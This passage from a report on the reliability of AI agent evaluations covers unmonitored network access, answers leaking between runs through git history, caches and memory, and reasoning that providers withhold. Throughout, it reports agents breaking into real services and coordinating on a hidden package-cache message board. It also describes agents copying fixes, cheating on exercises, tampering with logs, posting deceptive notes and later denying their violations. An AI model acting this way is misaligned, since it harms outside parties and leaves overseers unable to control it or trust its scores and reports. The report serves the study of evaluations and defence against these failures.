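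UK AISI had a serious reason to give agents network access, because its job is to find out the most that a model can do, and an agent that cannot download ordinary tools may look less capable than it is. But this doesn't explain why nobody was watching the connection. The institute could have kept the tests just as realistic and still set an alert for every message or file that an agent sent to an outside site.

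UK AISI is now adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run. It says it already used these network controls in all its other evaluations. It will allow internet access only where the evaluators can justify it, and it is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed. In a follow-up published on 23 October, UK AISI (2026) said these changes are based on the principle that the environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

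### Notes that later agents found

One agent in the UK AISI test left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge. It offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse the accounts and other material it had left behind. Later agents found the messages and followed them. According to Willison, one note to the next agent was disguised as an automated message and falsely stated that the malicious code had been approved and was waiting to be added to the project.

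Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Evaluators normally treat runs as independent, which would let them calculate a margin of error around that figure. But if some agents acted as they did because they had found an earlier agent's accounts, the nine runs were not all independent. The rate for agents that started with no such help could be lower than 21%. The same problem would affect a pass rate if the notes had contained part of a solution.

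The notes would have been hard to find in any single transcript. In one, an agent posts on GitHub, and in another, a later agent reads a page there. A reviewer has to compare the two to see that information passed between runs. Resetting the sandbox between runs would not have removed the notes, because they were on a public website that the institute did not control.

GitHub was also an unreliable record because the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless when someone publicly challenged the malicious code. UK AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. The removal was necessary to protect other users, but checking exactly what a post contained at a given moment now requires copies saved during the run.

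### Approved tools and sites that lead further

Evaluators often try to avoid both situations by permitting only a few services, but a single service can provide access to far more than the evaluator expected.

A package mirror can give an agent more access than the evaluator intended. Suppose the evaluator wants the agent working on the date library to be able to install missing packages but not browse the web, so they block everything except a mirror of the Python registry. If the mirror is a fixed copy made before the published fix came out, the agent can get only what is in the copy. But some mirrors fetch missing packages from the public registry on request. The agent could then install the newest release of the date library, which contains the fix, or a package that a stranger uploaded that morning. A log that records only which server the sandbox contacted will look the same in both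 cases.

Many sites that offer downloads also let users post material. UK AISI opened its connection so that agents could download tools, and one agent used it to open accounts on GitHub and post there. Programmers use PyPI mainly to install packages, but in the Mythos 5 run the agent published one. A rule that allows a site by name usually allows both downloads and uploads. Because most web traffic is encrypted, the network log may show only the site's name, the time and the amount of data sent each way. An unusually large upload would be a clue, but a short message to another agent would not stand out from ordinary requests.

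Anthropic has reported a case in which the approved service was one of its own tools. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that the company found in evaluations and everyday internal use. In one, Claude used outside web services to get around limits on its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages. In the others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.

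The fetch tool case is hard to review because each step can look legitimate. The agent calls a tool it has permission to use, the tool requests a web page, and the transcript records both. A reviewer who counts forbidden tool calls will find none. To see the problem, the reviewer has to know what the limits were meant to prevent and compare that with the content the tool returned.

Anthropic considers these actions much less serious than the break-ins and says the cases it found, during a review that began in July, had minimal impact. Some cases involved websites run by US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and withheld the organisations' names. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reported that the agents had been working on tasks that involved finding material online, and that one had sent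 false information about a homicide to the Philadelphia police.

Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can monitor and control its agents. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported the decision on 12 October. It goes much further than sealing off the hacking exercises, because it also covers tests in which using the web is part of the task.

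Removing live web access is a reasonable response to not knowing what agents are doing online, but it limits what an evaluation can measure. People use these models with live web access, and an evaluation without it may miss both the skill and the misbehaviour that appear when an agent deals with real sites, login pages and forms. Anthropic could observe the cases in the October report because its agents were online. Scores from before and after the change are also hard to compare, since a lower score could mean that the newer model is worse at research or that it no longer has the same sources.

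### Finding the answers to the test

Web access can inflate an agent's score even if the agent doesn't break into anything, because benchmark questions and answers often end up on public websites. Papers quote sample questions, programmers post their solutions, and people discuss hard questions on forums. An agent that searches for the wording of a question may find a page that contains the answer. Researchers call this search-time contamination, to distinguish it from the older problem of benchmark answers in a model's training data.

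An evaluator who suspects contaminated training data has to examine the data, which the model's developer may not share, or infer contamination from the model's behaviour. Search-time contamination happens during the run, so the evaluator can in principle find it in the pages the agent opened. This requires a record of the pages' text as well as their addresses, because a page with an innocent title may contain a full answer key, and the page may have changed by the time anyone checks. When the provider runs the search, the evaluator may not have the text at all.

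The effect on the score depends on how often the agent finds a published answer and how often it would have answered those questions correctly anyway. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the agent opens a page with the answer for 40 of them. If it gets all 40 right but would have got only 10 right on its own, its score is 3 percentage points too high. The inflation is c × (1 − a), where c is the share of questions for which the agent found and used a published answer (0.04 here) and a is the accuracy it would have had on those questions without it (0.25 here).

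Using the agent's overall accuracy for a would probably understate the inflation. Agents tend to search longest on questions they cannot answer easily, so the questions for which they find leaked answers are likely to be harder than average. In this example, if the agent gets 60% of the whole benchmark right, using 60% for a gives an inflation of 1.6 points, about half the real figure.

An inflation of 3 points may not matter for a rough estimate of an agent's ability, but it matters a great deal in a close comparison. A second agent that searches more persistently might find 80 published answers and gain 6 points, so it would appear 3 points better than the first even if the two were equally good at the work the benchmark is meant to test. Comparisons between years can be distorted in a similar way. More pages discuss a benchmark the longer it has been public, so a model tested this year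 has more answers to find than one tested last year.

Whether a found answer inflates the score depends on what the test is meant to measure, as with the copied repair for the date library. Finding a fact in an ordinary web source, such as a company's annual report, is fair evidence of research skill, but finding it in a list of benchmark answers is not. A correct answer looks the same either way, so a reviewer needs to know which page the agent got it from.

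Evaluators can estimate the effect by rerunning the contaminated questions after blocking the pages that contain the answers. The drop in the score is a useful estimate, but it can be too large if a blocked site also contained legitimate sources that the agent needed, or too small if other sites have copies of the answers. Replacing the live internet with a saved copy of the web protects outside organisations from harm, but the saved pages can also contain the answers.

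Some of the actions in Anthropic's October report could have inflated scores in a different way. If an agent gets around a fee to reach a database and finds the right answer there, an automatic grader will mark the answer as correct. The evaluator will then credit the agent with skill at finding public information and miss that it acted harmfully by taking information it had no right to use.

### Failed runs that conceal harm

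Some of the worst behaviour in the network incidents occurred in unsuccessful runs, so a review of only passing runs, like Terminal-Bench's, would have missed it.

According to Anthropic, the PyPI run ended when the session timed out, while the agent was preparing another malicious package. By then the agent had entered a real company's database. A grader that looked only for the flag in the final submission would have given this run the same score as one in which the agent spent 30 hours making no progress. The internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. A test that rewards only the flag would also count this as a failure, although stopping was the behaviour Anthropic most wanted to see.

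A score of 0 could therefore mean that the agent lacked the skill, that it attacked a real company and ran out of time, or that it recognised a real target and gave up. Readers would draw very different conclusions about safety from each, so they would need at least a list of the outside systems the agent contacted and a note of why the run ended. Similarly, in the UK AISI attacks, the attempt to insert malicious code failed because a person rejected it. There was no successful attack for a grader to detect, but the attempt was the most important finding of the evaluation.

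### Blocked connections that look like inability

Blocking network access can also lead evaluators to wrong conclusions. In the date library example, the agent tries to install a missing package and the sandbox refuses the connection. If the installer prints a vague error, the agent may spend hours looking for a fault in the code, or write its own replacement for the package and get it wrong. The hidden tests then fail, and the evaluator concludes that the agent cannot fix the bug. A log of refused connections would show that the agent never had the package it needed.

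Such a log would also be useful for safety. Suppose the agent requested the page with the published fix and the sandbox refused. The score is accurate because the agent gained nothing, but the agent tried to break the rule. If the harness records only successful connections, this run will look the same as one in which the agent never tried. Even with the log, the reviewer would need the transcript to tell a deliberate attempt from an automatic request by software.

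In at least two of the Anthropic incidents, the agents turned to the internet after they had trouble reaching the simulated target. Anthropic does not attribute that trouble to a fault in the exercise. But when an agent cannot reach its target, the evaluator should find out whether any agent could have, because failing to reach an unreachable target is not evidence about skill. Someone can easily test this by trying to connect to the target from the agent's machine before the evaluation starts. The same check could reveal whether the machine can reach the outside world.

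UK AISI also found that, in a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. Failures in those runs could reflect the faulty prompt, and UK AISI thinks that tasks which seem impossible may also push agents towards forbidden methods. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since the agent acted the same way in some runs with the correct instructions. UK AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

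## Files, caches and shared services that carry information between runs

Evaluators usually give an agent the same task several times and average the results, because its behaviour varies between attempts. This only works if every run starts from the same clean state, since otherwise the score partly depends on what an earlier agent left behind. The runs also have to be independent of each other. In the UK AISI test they were not, because later agents followed an earlier agent's public notes.

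Harnesses try to guarantee both by creating a new container for each run. A container is a sandbox that the harness builds from a stored template, called an image, and deletes afterwards. Ten attempts at the date library bug would use ten containers, each with the same faulty code and without changes from the other attempts. But deleting a container removes only what was inside it. If the image contains the answer, all ten attempts start with it. A package server, a memory file or a store of earlier model responses sits outside the container and persists between attempts.

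### A fix stored in the project's own history

In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench. According to OpenAI, the agent is meant to see the original bug description and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests.

Most software projects use Git, a program that keeps every saved version of the code, called a commit, in a hidden folder. Resetting a project to an old commit changes the visible files, but later commits, including the one with the fix, can stay in the hidden folder. An agent can find them with the command programmers use every day to read a project's history.

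In 2025 Kahn and others reported that agents on SWE-bench were reading the repository's later history, the case that Kirgis and colleagues cite. The benchmark's team had written code to hide that history and believed it worked. Team members said only newer models seemed to use the loophole, and only in a small fraction of runs, but they based that estimate on a quick search and had no automatic way to check the existing transcripts. Reading the history takes an ordinary tool call, so the evidence was already in those transcripts.

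The team then removed the later history from its images and did more cleaning in early 2026, according to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-tool company Cursor. Jain had been using copies of the images from before the repair, and other evaluators may have been too. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) ran SWE-bench Verified with recent models and still found agents reading the later history and copying the human fix.

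The cleaning was also incomplete. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) examined SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, and found that the code for building its images cleaned only the Python projects. For the others, it cut the link to the project's online copy but left the local history intact. Agents could use reference numbers in the task descriptions to find the fixes in that history. After the later history was removed, none of the eight models scored higher on the 300 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points, Kimi 2.6's by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.

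An image can contain answers even if it includes no history. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research. In one task, the agent must run three scripts and report the labels on the lines of the final plot. Mohl and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 had opened the plotting script, where the labels are written out, and answered without running anything.

### What rescoring showed

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) isolates the effect of the leaked history better than any other comparison. It used SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind with 731 public tasks. Models attempted the tasks in the official containers, and then in containers with identical files but no later history. These are some of the results:

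| Model | Official containers | Later history removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | −6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | −14.4 |

Opus 4.6 beat the older Opus 4.5 by about 3 points in the official containers but trailed it by about 3 without the leak. Of the 13 models in the main comparison, only Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 changed by more than 1.2 points. The leak helps only agents that read the history while exploring the project, so subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct a leaderboard.

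The leak's effect on scores also depends on the prompt. Qwen3.6 27B scored 49.7% in the cleaned containers with the ordinary prompt and 51.4% in the official containers with the same prompt. Its score in the official containers rose to 66.8% when the instructions told it to read a file's history before editing it, which many programmers would consider good practice. The leak therefore added about 2 points under the ordinary prompt and 17 under the prompt to read the history.

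Counting how often agents looked at the fix is a poor substitute for rerunning the test. The study counted tasks that an agent solved after displaying the exact commit with the fix. The share was 4.7% for Opus 4.6 and 5.3% for GPT-5.4, yet Opus 4.6 lost about twice as many points as GPT-5.4 in the rerun. The count misses agents that learned the fix from a neighbouring commit and includes agents that would have solved the task anyway.

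Jain blocked access to both the project's history and the web, and found larger drops. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The leftover history files probably explain less of Opus 4.8's drop than web access does. A model that reviewed the 731 Opus 4.8 transcripts found that the agent had looked up the fix on the web in 57% of them and in the project's history in 9%.

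The two studies got different results for Opus 4.6. Its score fell by less than 1 point in Jain's test, even when web access was also blocked, and by almost 7 points in the other. Jain says the size of the gap depends on the prompts, and the two studies also used different scaffolds. That could explain the different results, but it also means an evaluator can't apply another team's correction to their own results.

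The effect was larger on the Commit0 benchmark, where agents have to rewrite code that the designers removed from a project. The removed code was still in the project's history. *Hodoscope* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 50.0% to 18.8% after the maintainers fixed this, and that four other models each fell by about 12.5 points. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had only 16 tasks. If so, the four other models each lost two tasks, which could be chance for any one of them, while MiniMax-M2.5 lost five.

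How much history to remove is a matter of judgement. Jain deletes all of it and gives the agent a project with a single commit. The SWE-Bench Pro comparison kept everything up to the bug. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out that when a bug brings back an old fault, an older commit may already contain the answer. That supports deleting everything if the test is meant to measure diagnosis from the code alone. But a programmer would be sensible to look up how someone fixed the fault last time, and Jain accepts that some evaluations should test this kind of skill. Removing future commits doesn't weaken the test, because no programmer would have access to them.

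An agent that copies a fix may still be able to solve the task itself. In one case in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Opus 4.7 copied the fix for a bug in Ansible, a program for managing servers, but fresh runs passed legitimately after the benchmark was repaired. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 original tasks and blocks lookups during the run. It reports that the best systems now solve almost every task, though they could have memorised some of the fixes in training, since the fixes are older than the models.

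### Notes in a shared package cache

A reader could find the SWE-bench problem in a single transcript. At OpenAI in 2026, however, agents passed information to one another through a service that many runs shared, and the pattern was spread across hundreds of transcripts.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how agents used a package cache as a message board. Each run in OpenAI's research environment had its own container. The containers installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores copies of packages, so that agents would not have to contact public registries. Many runs logged in with the same credential.

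On 8 May, during training, an agent whose task required files it could not reach accidentally left a file in the cache. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file reasoned that some other agent might have it, and left a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential allowed them to write to the cache, so they did not have to break into anything.

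Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, along with some cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The first alert came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to runs of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws, and saw that the agents were using the package cache to leave messages for one another. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

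Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity made the cache unavailable, which set off an alert on 5 July. This time the responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the cache. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving the shared credential to new runs. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

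On 8 July, after the notes on the first message board had been cleared, agents set up a new board in an internal Artifactory installation. The agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. OpenAI later found that this training, which clearing the notes could not undo, had rewarded improvised communication of this kind. That probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model.

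Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for the solutions to their test tasks. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure and showed no connection to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its intrusion, and that OpenAI's Artifactory address had come up in its investigation.

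OpenAI therefore made the link nine days after the intrusion began, but almost eight weeks after its staff first saw the message board.

A transcript from one of these runs might show an agent writing an odd file to a package cache. The transcript of an agent that read the board would contain some of the other agents' messages, so a careful reader might have suspected that a group was at work. Neither transcript could show how many agents took part, which of them acted on a message or what they did next. To find that out, someone had to compare many transcripts or examine the cache itself. The stored logs seem to have been intact. OpenAI found that some agents had tried to tamper with their message logs, but none of the attempts it observed changed what its graders or monitors received.

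On 26 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), an outside assessment by two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor. According to the summary of its main findings in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

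The board also made the test results hard to interpret. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this unsolved group. Agents therefore shared information mostly about the hardest tasks, where an evaluator could mistake a single borrowed answer for a new ability. Sharing also made models harder to compare. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol used the same board as the research model, and one of them used a Hugging Face credential that it found there. On 19 July, agents running on another model regained administrator control using material that earlier agents had left in the cache. An evaluator who saw only their transcripts might credit that model with a complete break-in, when other agents had done much of the work.

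One agent replaced the cache's copy of a trusted test image with its own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used it. If one had, it would have started in an environment that another agent had prepared.

### Memory features

Some agents have a memory feature that saves notes to a file or database and loads them at the start of the next session, so that users don't have to repeat themselves. In an evaluation, this lets a later attempt benefit from an earlier one. The first attempt at the date library might fail but leave a note about which file calculates leap years. The second attempt could then start with that file and pass. As a result, the average over ten attempts depends partly on how well the agent takes notes.

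To measure how an agent handles an unfamiliar bug, the evaluator should empty the agent's memory before every run. Doing the same for an assistant that will work on one project for months would understate its usefulness. A better test would give the assistant a series of tasks with memory switched on, then repeat the whole series several times, starting each time from an empty memory. In either case, the evaluator should save a copy of the memory before each run, because the transcript may show only the notes that the agent opened.

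Switching the feature off may not be enough, because agents in OpenAI's training runs sometimes wrote notes into shared infrastructure as external memory.

### Stored model responses

The harness can also carry information between runs without any action by the agent. To save time and money, an evaluator can have it store the model's responses and reuse them whenever the same request is repeated. This is useful for testing changes to a grader on the same answers.

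Inspect has an optional cache for model responses. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, it reuses a response only if the model's name and address, message history, generation settings, tools and epoch number all match. The epoch number identifies the attempt, so by default the second attempt at a task cannot receive responses stored during the first.

An evaluator can turn off that separation with one setting. The second attempt would then start with the same prompt and receive the first attempt's cached opening response. It would run the same command in an identical sandbox and usually get the same output, so its next request would match too. The copying would continue until some output differed, perhaps because it contained the time of day. Ten attempts could be one attempt recorded ten times, which would make the agent look perfectly consistent.

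Even with the default setting, caching can spoil a repeat of the whole evaluation. Stored responses last for a week, and the matching conditions don't include which evaluation a response came from, although evaluators can add their own label. Someone who ran a test on Monday and repeated it on Thursday to check the result could get Monday's responses back, attempt by attempt, in which case the close agreement between the two runs would not show that the result held up.

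A cache can also return an old model version's responses after a name such as "gpt-5.5" has been updated to point to a newer version. The evaluator would then credit the new version with the old one's score. UK AISI recommends using model names that include the version's date.

NVIDIA's evaluation software looks up stored responses by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the request. Identical requests have the same hash, so a second attempt can receive the response stored from the first. An evaluator who wants separate attempts should check that their requests differ, or leave the cache off.

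Model companies also offer prompt caching, which is harmless in this respect. It avoids reprocessing text the model has already received, but the model still writes a new response each time.

### How much dependent runs are worth

Runs that influence one another contain less information than the same number of independent runs. Suppose an evaluator has n runs in equal groups of m, and that runs affect each other only within a group. Let r be the correlation between the results of two runs in the same group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Each run is correlated with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average score by 1 + (m − 1)r. The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would give the same precision:

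n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

As an illustration, 100 runs might fall into groups of 10, with a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes in the same group. Dividing 100 by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 shows that these runs are equivalent to about 27 independent runs. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 27), or 9.6 percentage points, instead of 5. An evaluator who treats all 100 runs as independent would report a 95% margin of about 10 points either way, when the correct margin is about 19.

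A service that all the runs share is worse. If the 100 runs form a single group with the same correlation r, they provide only as much information as 3.3 independent runs, and adding runs could not raise that number above 1/r, which is also about 3.3. Giving each small group of runs its own copy of the service would help far more than adding runs.

The formula requires the evaluator to know which runs belong together. An evaluator who doesn't know that the runs share a message board will treat them as independent and report the narrow margin. The formula also corrects only the margin, so if shared notes helped agents pass, the average will still be too high.

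In ordinary results, attempts at the same task are already strongly correlated because some tasks are harder than others. On SWE-Bench Pro in the official containers, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 57.5% of tasks with one attempt at each and 63.1% with two. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, two attempts would have solved about 82%. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.77 between attempts at the same task. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* gives the score a margin of 1.6 points, which treats all 3,655 attempts as independent. With five correlated attempts per task, they provide only as much information as about 900 independent attempts, which makes the margin 3.2 points.

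The wider margin applies to claims about similar bugs in general. For a claim about these 731 tasks alone, their difficulty is fixed and adds no uncertainty. Most of the correlation between attempts at the same task presumably comes from the task's difficulty, not from information passed between runs. Because these attempts tend to agree even without a leak, a leak is harder to notice.

Dependence between runs also weakens transcript audits. Mohl and colleagues calculate that if people read about 75 transcripts and find no violations, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of runs contain one. They assume that readers catch 80% of violations, so at a true rate of 5% each transcript has a 4% chance of revealing one, and the chance of finding none in 75 is about 5%. The calculation also assumes that the transcripts are independent. If a leftover answer affected one batch of runs and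 the 75 transcripts came from other batches, the readers would find nothing.

### Leftovers that make the next run fail

When agents overloaded OpenAI's package cache on 4 July, runs that needed packages from it could not get them. An affected run's transcript would show a failed installation but not that other agents had caused it, so a grader would just record a failure.

Sharing a machine can lower scores even when nothing breaks. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found that when several Terminal-Bench 2 tasks ran on one machine, they shared its network bandwidth, so packages took longer to download and agents had less time left to solve the task. Removing the limits on time and memory raised scores by 5 to 10 points. That gain reflects every effect of the limits, so sharing alone probably lowers scores by less.

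Reusing a sandbox can cause more lasting damage. One attempt at the date library might change a configuration file, fill the disk or leave a program running in the background. The next agent could then write a correct fix and still fail the hidden tests because of those changes. Evaluators can look for failures that cluster on one machine or follow one run, and then repeat the failed attempts in new containers. If the agent passes much more often there, the leftover changes probably caused the failures.

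Starting a new container does not help if the image is wrong. On two SWE-bench Verified tasks from Astropy, an astronomy library, correct fixes fail because of faults in the setup. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The image included a copy of jq in which the bug was already fixed, so the agent could not reproduce it. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Another agent might have reported that there was nothing to fix, and the evaluator would have attributed that failure to a lack of skill.

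Stored responses and memories can spread a failure as easily as a success. If ten attempts share a response cache and the first response is a refusal, all ten will refuse, so a refusal that might have happened once in ten attempts looks like the agent's consistent behavior. An agent that saves a wrong diagnosis in its memory may start every later attempt from that mistake.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 grades every fix in a clean container, which protects the tests from anything the agent left in its own sandbox. But the grader receives only the agent's changes to the code. If the date library fix depended on the missing package that the agent installed, and the clean container lacks it, a correct fix will fail.

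## Reasoning that is withheld, summarised or never written

An evaluator who has every file, command and network request from a run may still not know why the agent acted as it did. Suppose the agent working on the date library opens one file and changes the right four lines straight away. It may have worked out the leap-year rule, or it may have remembered the published fix from its training data. Its actions would look the same either way, and the only evidence of which it did might be in its raw reasoning.

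Four things can keep that evidence from the evaluator. The model company may withhold the raw reasoning, or return a substitute such as a summary or an encrypted block. The model may have written no reasoning before that particular action, or written reasoning that did not reflect what drove the action. The company can fix the first two problems by giving the evaluator the original reasoning. This does not help if the model wrote none, and it can mislead the evaluator if the reasoning is inaccurate.

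### What the model companies return

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all keep raw reasoning out of their ordinary developer interfaces. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns it. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on Claude Opus 4.7 and most later models they have to request it. If they don't, the response contains a reasoning block with an empty text field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The evaluator's software has to send that block back with each tool result so that Claude can continue its earlier reasoning, but the evaluator cannot read the encrypted text.

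OpenAI also returns reasoning summaries only on request and encrypts the full reasoning. Since GPT-5.6, its models can by default draw on their reasoning from earlier turns, so part of what the model reads at each step is text the evaluator has never seen. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's interface drops earlier reasoning if the harness has edited the history before it, for instance by rewriting an old tool result. This could cause an agent to lose its plan halfway through a task and start repeating itself, which the evaluator might mistake for poor planning. The response includes a field that reports such removals, so the evaluator can rule out this cause if the harness saves the field.

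Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, describes a similar arrangement. By default, developers get only the final output. They can request summaries of the reasoning, and an encrypted signature carries the reasoning from one turn to the next.

AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. Anthropic says it summarises to prevent misuse. It also discourages asking the model to write out its thoughts in the answer instead, and several recent Claude models may refuse such a request. An evaluator whose standing prompt tells the agent to "show all your reasoning" could therefore get refusals that look like task failures.

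Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but an evaluator may be looking for something that was not a key idea. If the agent wrote thousands of words about leap years and one sentence about remembering the published fix, a good summary of its approach to the bug could leave that sentence out.

The best evidence on how much summaries lose is indirect. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents attempted a hidden side task while working on a different one, and monitors tried to catch them. When the agent was GPT-5, letting the monitor read its reasoning raised the share caught by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR suggests this could be partly because the Sonnet 4.5 reasoning it had was summarised. The two models may also differ in how openly they write about a side task, so the comparison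 can't show how much of the gap the summaries caused. Testing a monitor on the raw reasoning and then on summaries from the same runs would measure the effect of summarising directly.

Outside evaluators can sometimes negotiate access to a model's raw reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR raw reasoning from their most capable internal models. Readers of an evaluator's report may still not see that reasoning. Lucas Sato, who worked on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, said METR had redacted some longer extracts of the model's reasoning in the published version. Sato said the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions, but outside readers can't check METR's interpretation of those passages.

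### When the model writes nothing

Recent models decide how much to reason before each step. A response with no reasoning block means that Claude skipped reasoning, as it may on a simple request, while an empty block with an encrypted copy means that Claude reasoned and Anthropic withheld the text. OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens, which allows a similar check. For Gemini, the token count is more useful than the signature, because Google includes a signature even when the model has barely reasoned. If a harness saves only readable text, a reviewer cannot tell whether the model skipped reasoning or the provider withheld it.

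The evaluator's own settings can also switch reasoning off. Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't reason unless the developer turns the feature on. On models that let a harness force Claude to use a tool, the forced response starts with the tool call and contains no reasoning. If the harness changes the reasoning setting between a tool call and its result, Anthropic's interface disables reasoning for that request without returning an error. Each of these removes evidence and can also lower the score, since Anthropic recommends reasoning to improve performance on long agentic tasks.

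### UK AISI's cheating study

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) shows how often evaluators find no useful reasoning next to the actions they most want to understand. The institute studied five models on capture-the-flag exercises, each with a defined scope and rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

A language-model monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run and flagged attempts to cheat. UK AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it against examples of cheating that people had found. Because the monitor can still miss cases, the institute treats the results as lower bounds. The figures in the table come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, a news report on the study.

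| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Reasoning about the cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) | Not analysed, for lack of full access |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | No sign of the violation in 40% of cases |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | Not analysed, for lack of full access |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | No reasoning written in 87% of cases |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | Sometimes considered the rules and went ahead |

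The models' exact order is uncertain. With 475 independent runs, the margin of error on GPT-5.4's rate would be about plus or minus 3 percentage points, and repeated attempts at the same exercises would make it wider. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the gap between 12.6% and 11.4% could easily be chance. UK AISI found no clear link between capability and rate of cheating, although five models are too few to rule out a modest trend. It thinks the details of training matter more.

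Common forms of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The GPT models mostly did the first two, while the Claude models more often got around sandbox restrictions. In one case, UK AISI had misconfigured an exercise so that nobody could solve it. The agent used an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but the institute says it could have worked against a less secure design.

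UK AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They did not reliably acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when a model named the action, it often said the action was allowed, which the institute says may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. An admission is more useful, because the reviewer then at least knows which action to look at.

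The models' reasoning was an unreliable guide too. Opus 4.7 rarely wrote anything before the action because it chose at each step whether to reason. GPT-5.6 Sol usually did write something, but in 40% of cases the text contained no hint that the action was prohibited. Opus 4.7's missing reasoning is obvious to a reviewer, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning could reassure someone who read it without checking the action. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview sometimes wrote about whether a step would be cheating and then took it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether an action was within the rules and then chose another prohibited action instead.

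The 40% figure may be too low. The monitor read the reasoning as well as the actions, so it probably missed cheating more often when the reasoning did not mention it. Comparing models is also difficult because UK AISI did not have full reasoning for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, which left the monitor with less evidence. GPT-5.4 still had the highest rate of detected cheating, which suggests that its cheating was often visible in its actions.

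### How much work a model can do without writing

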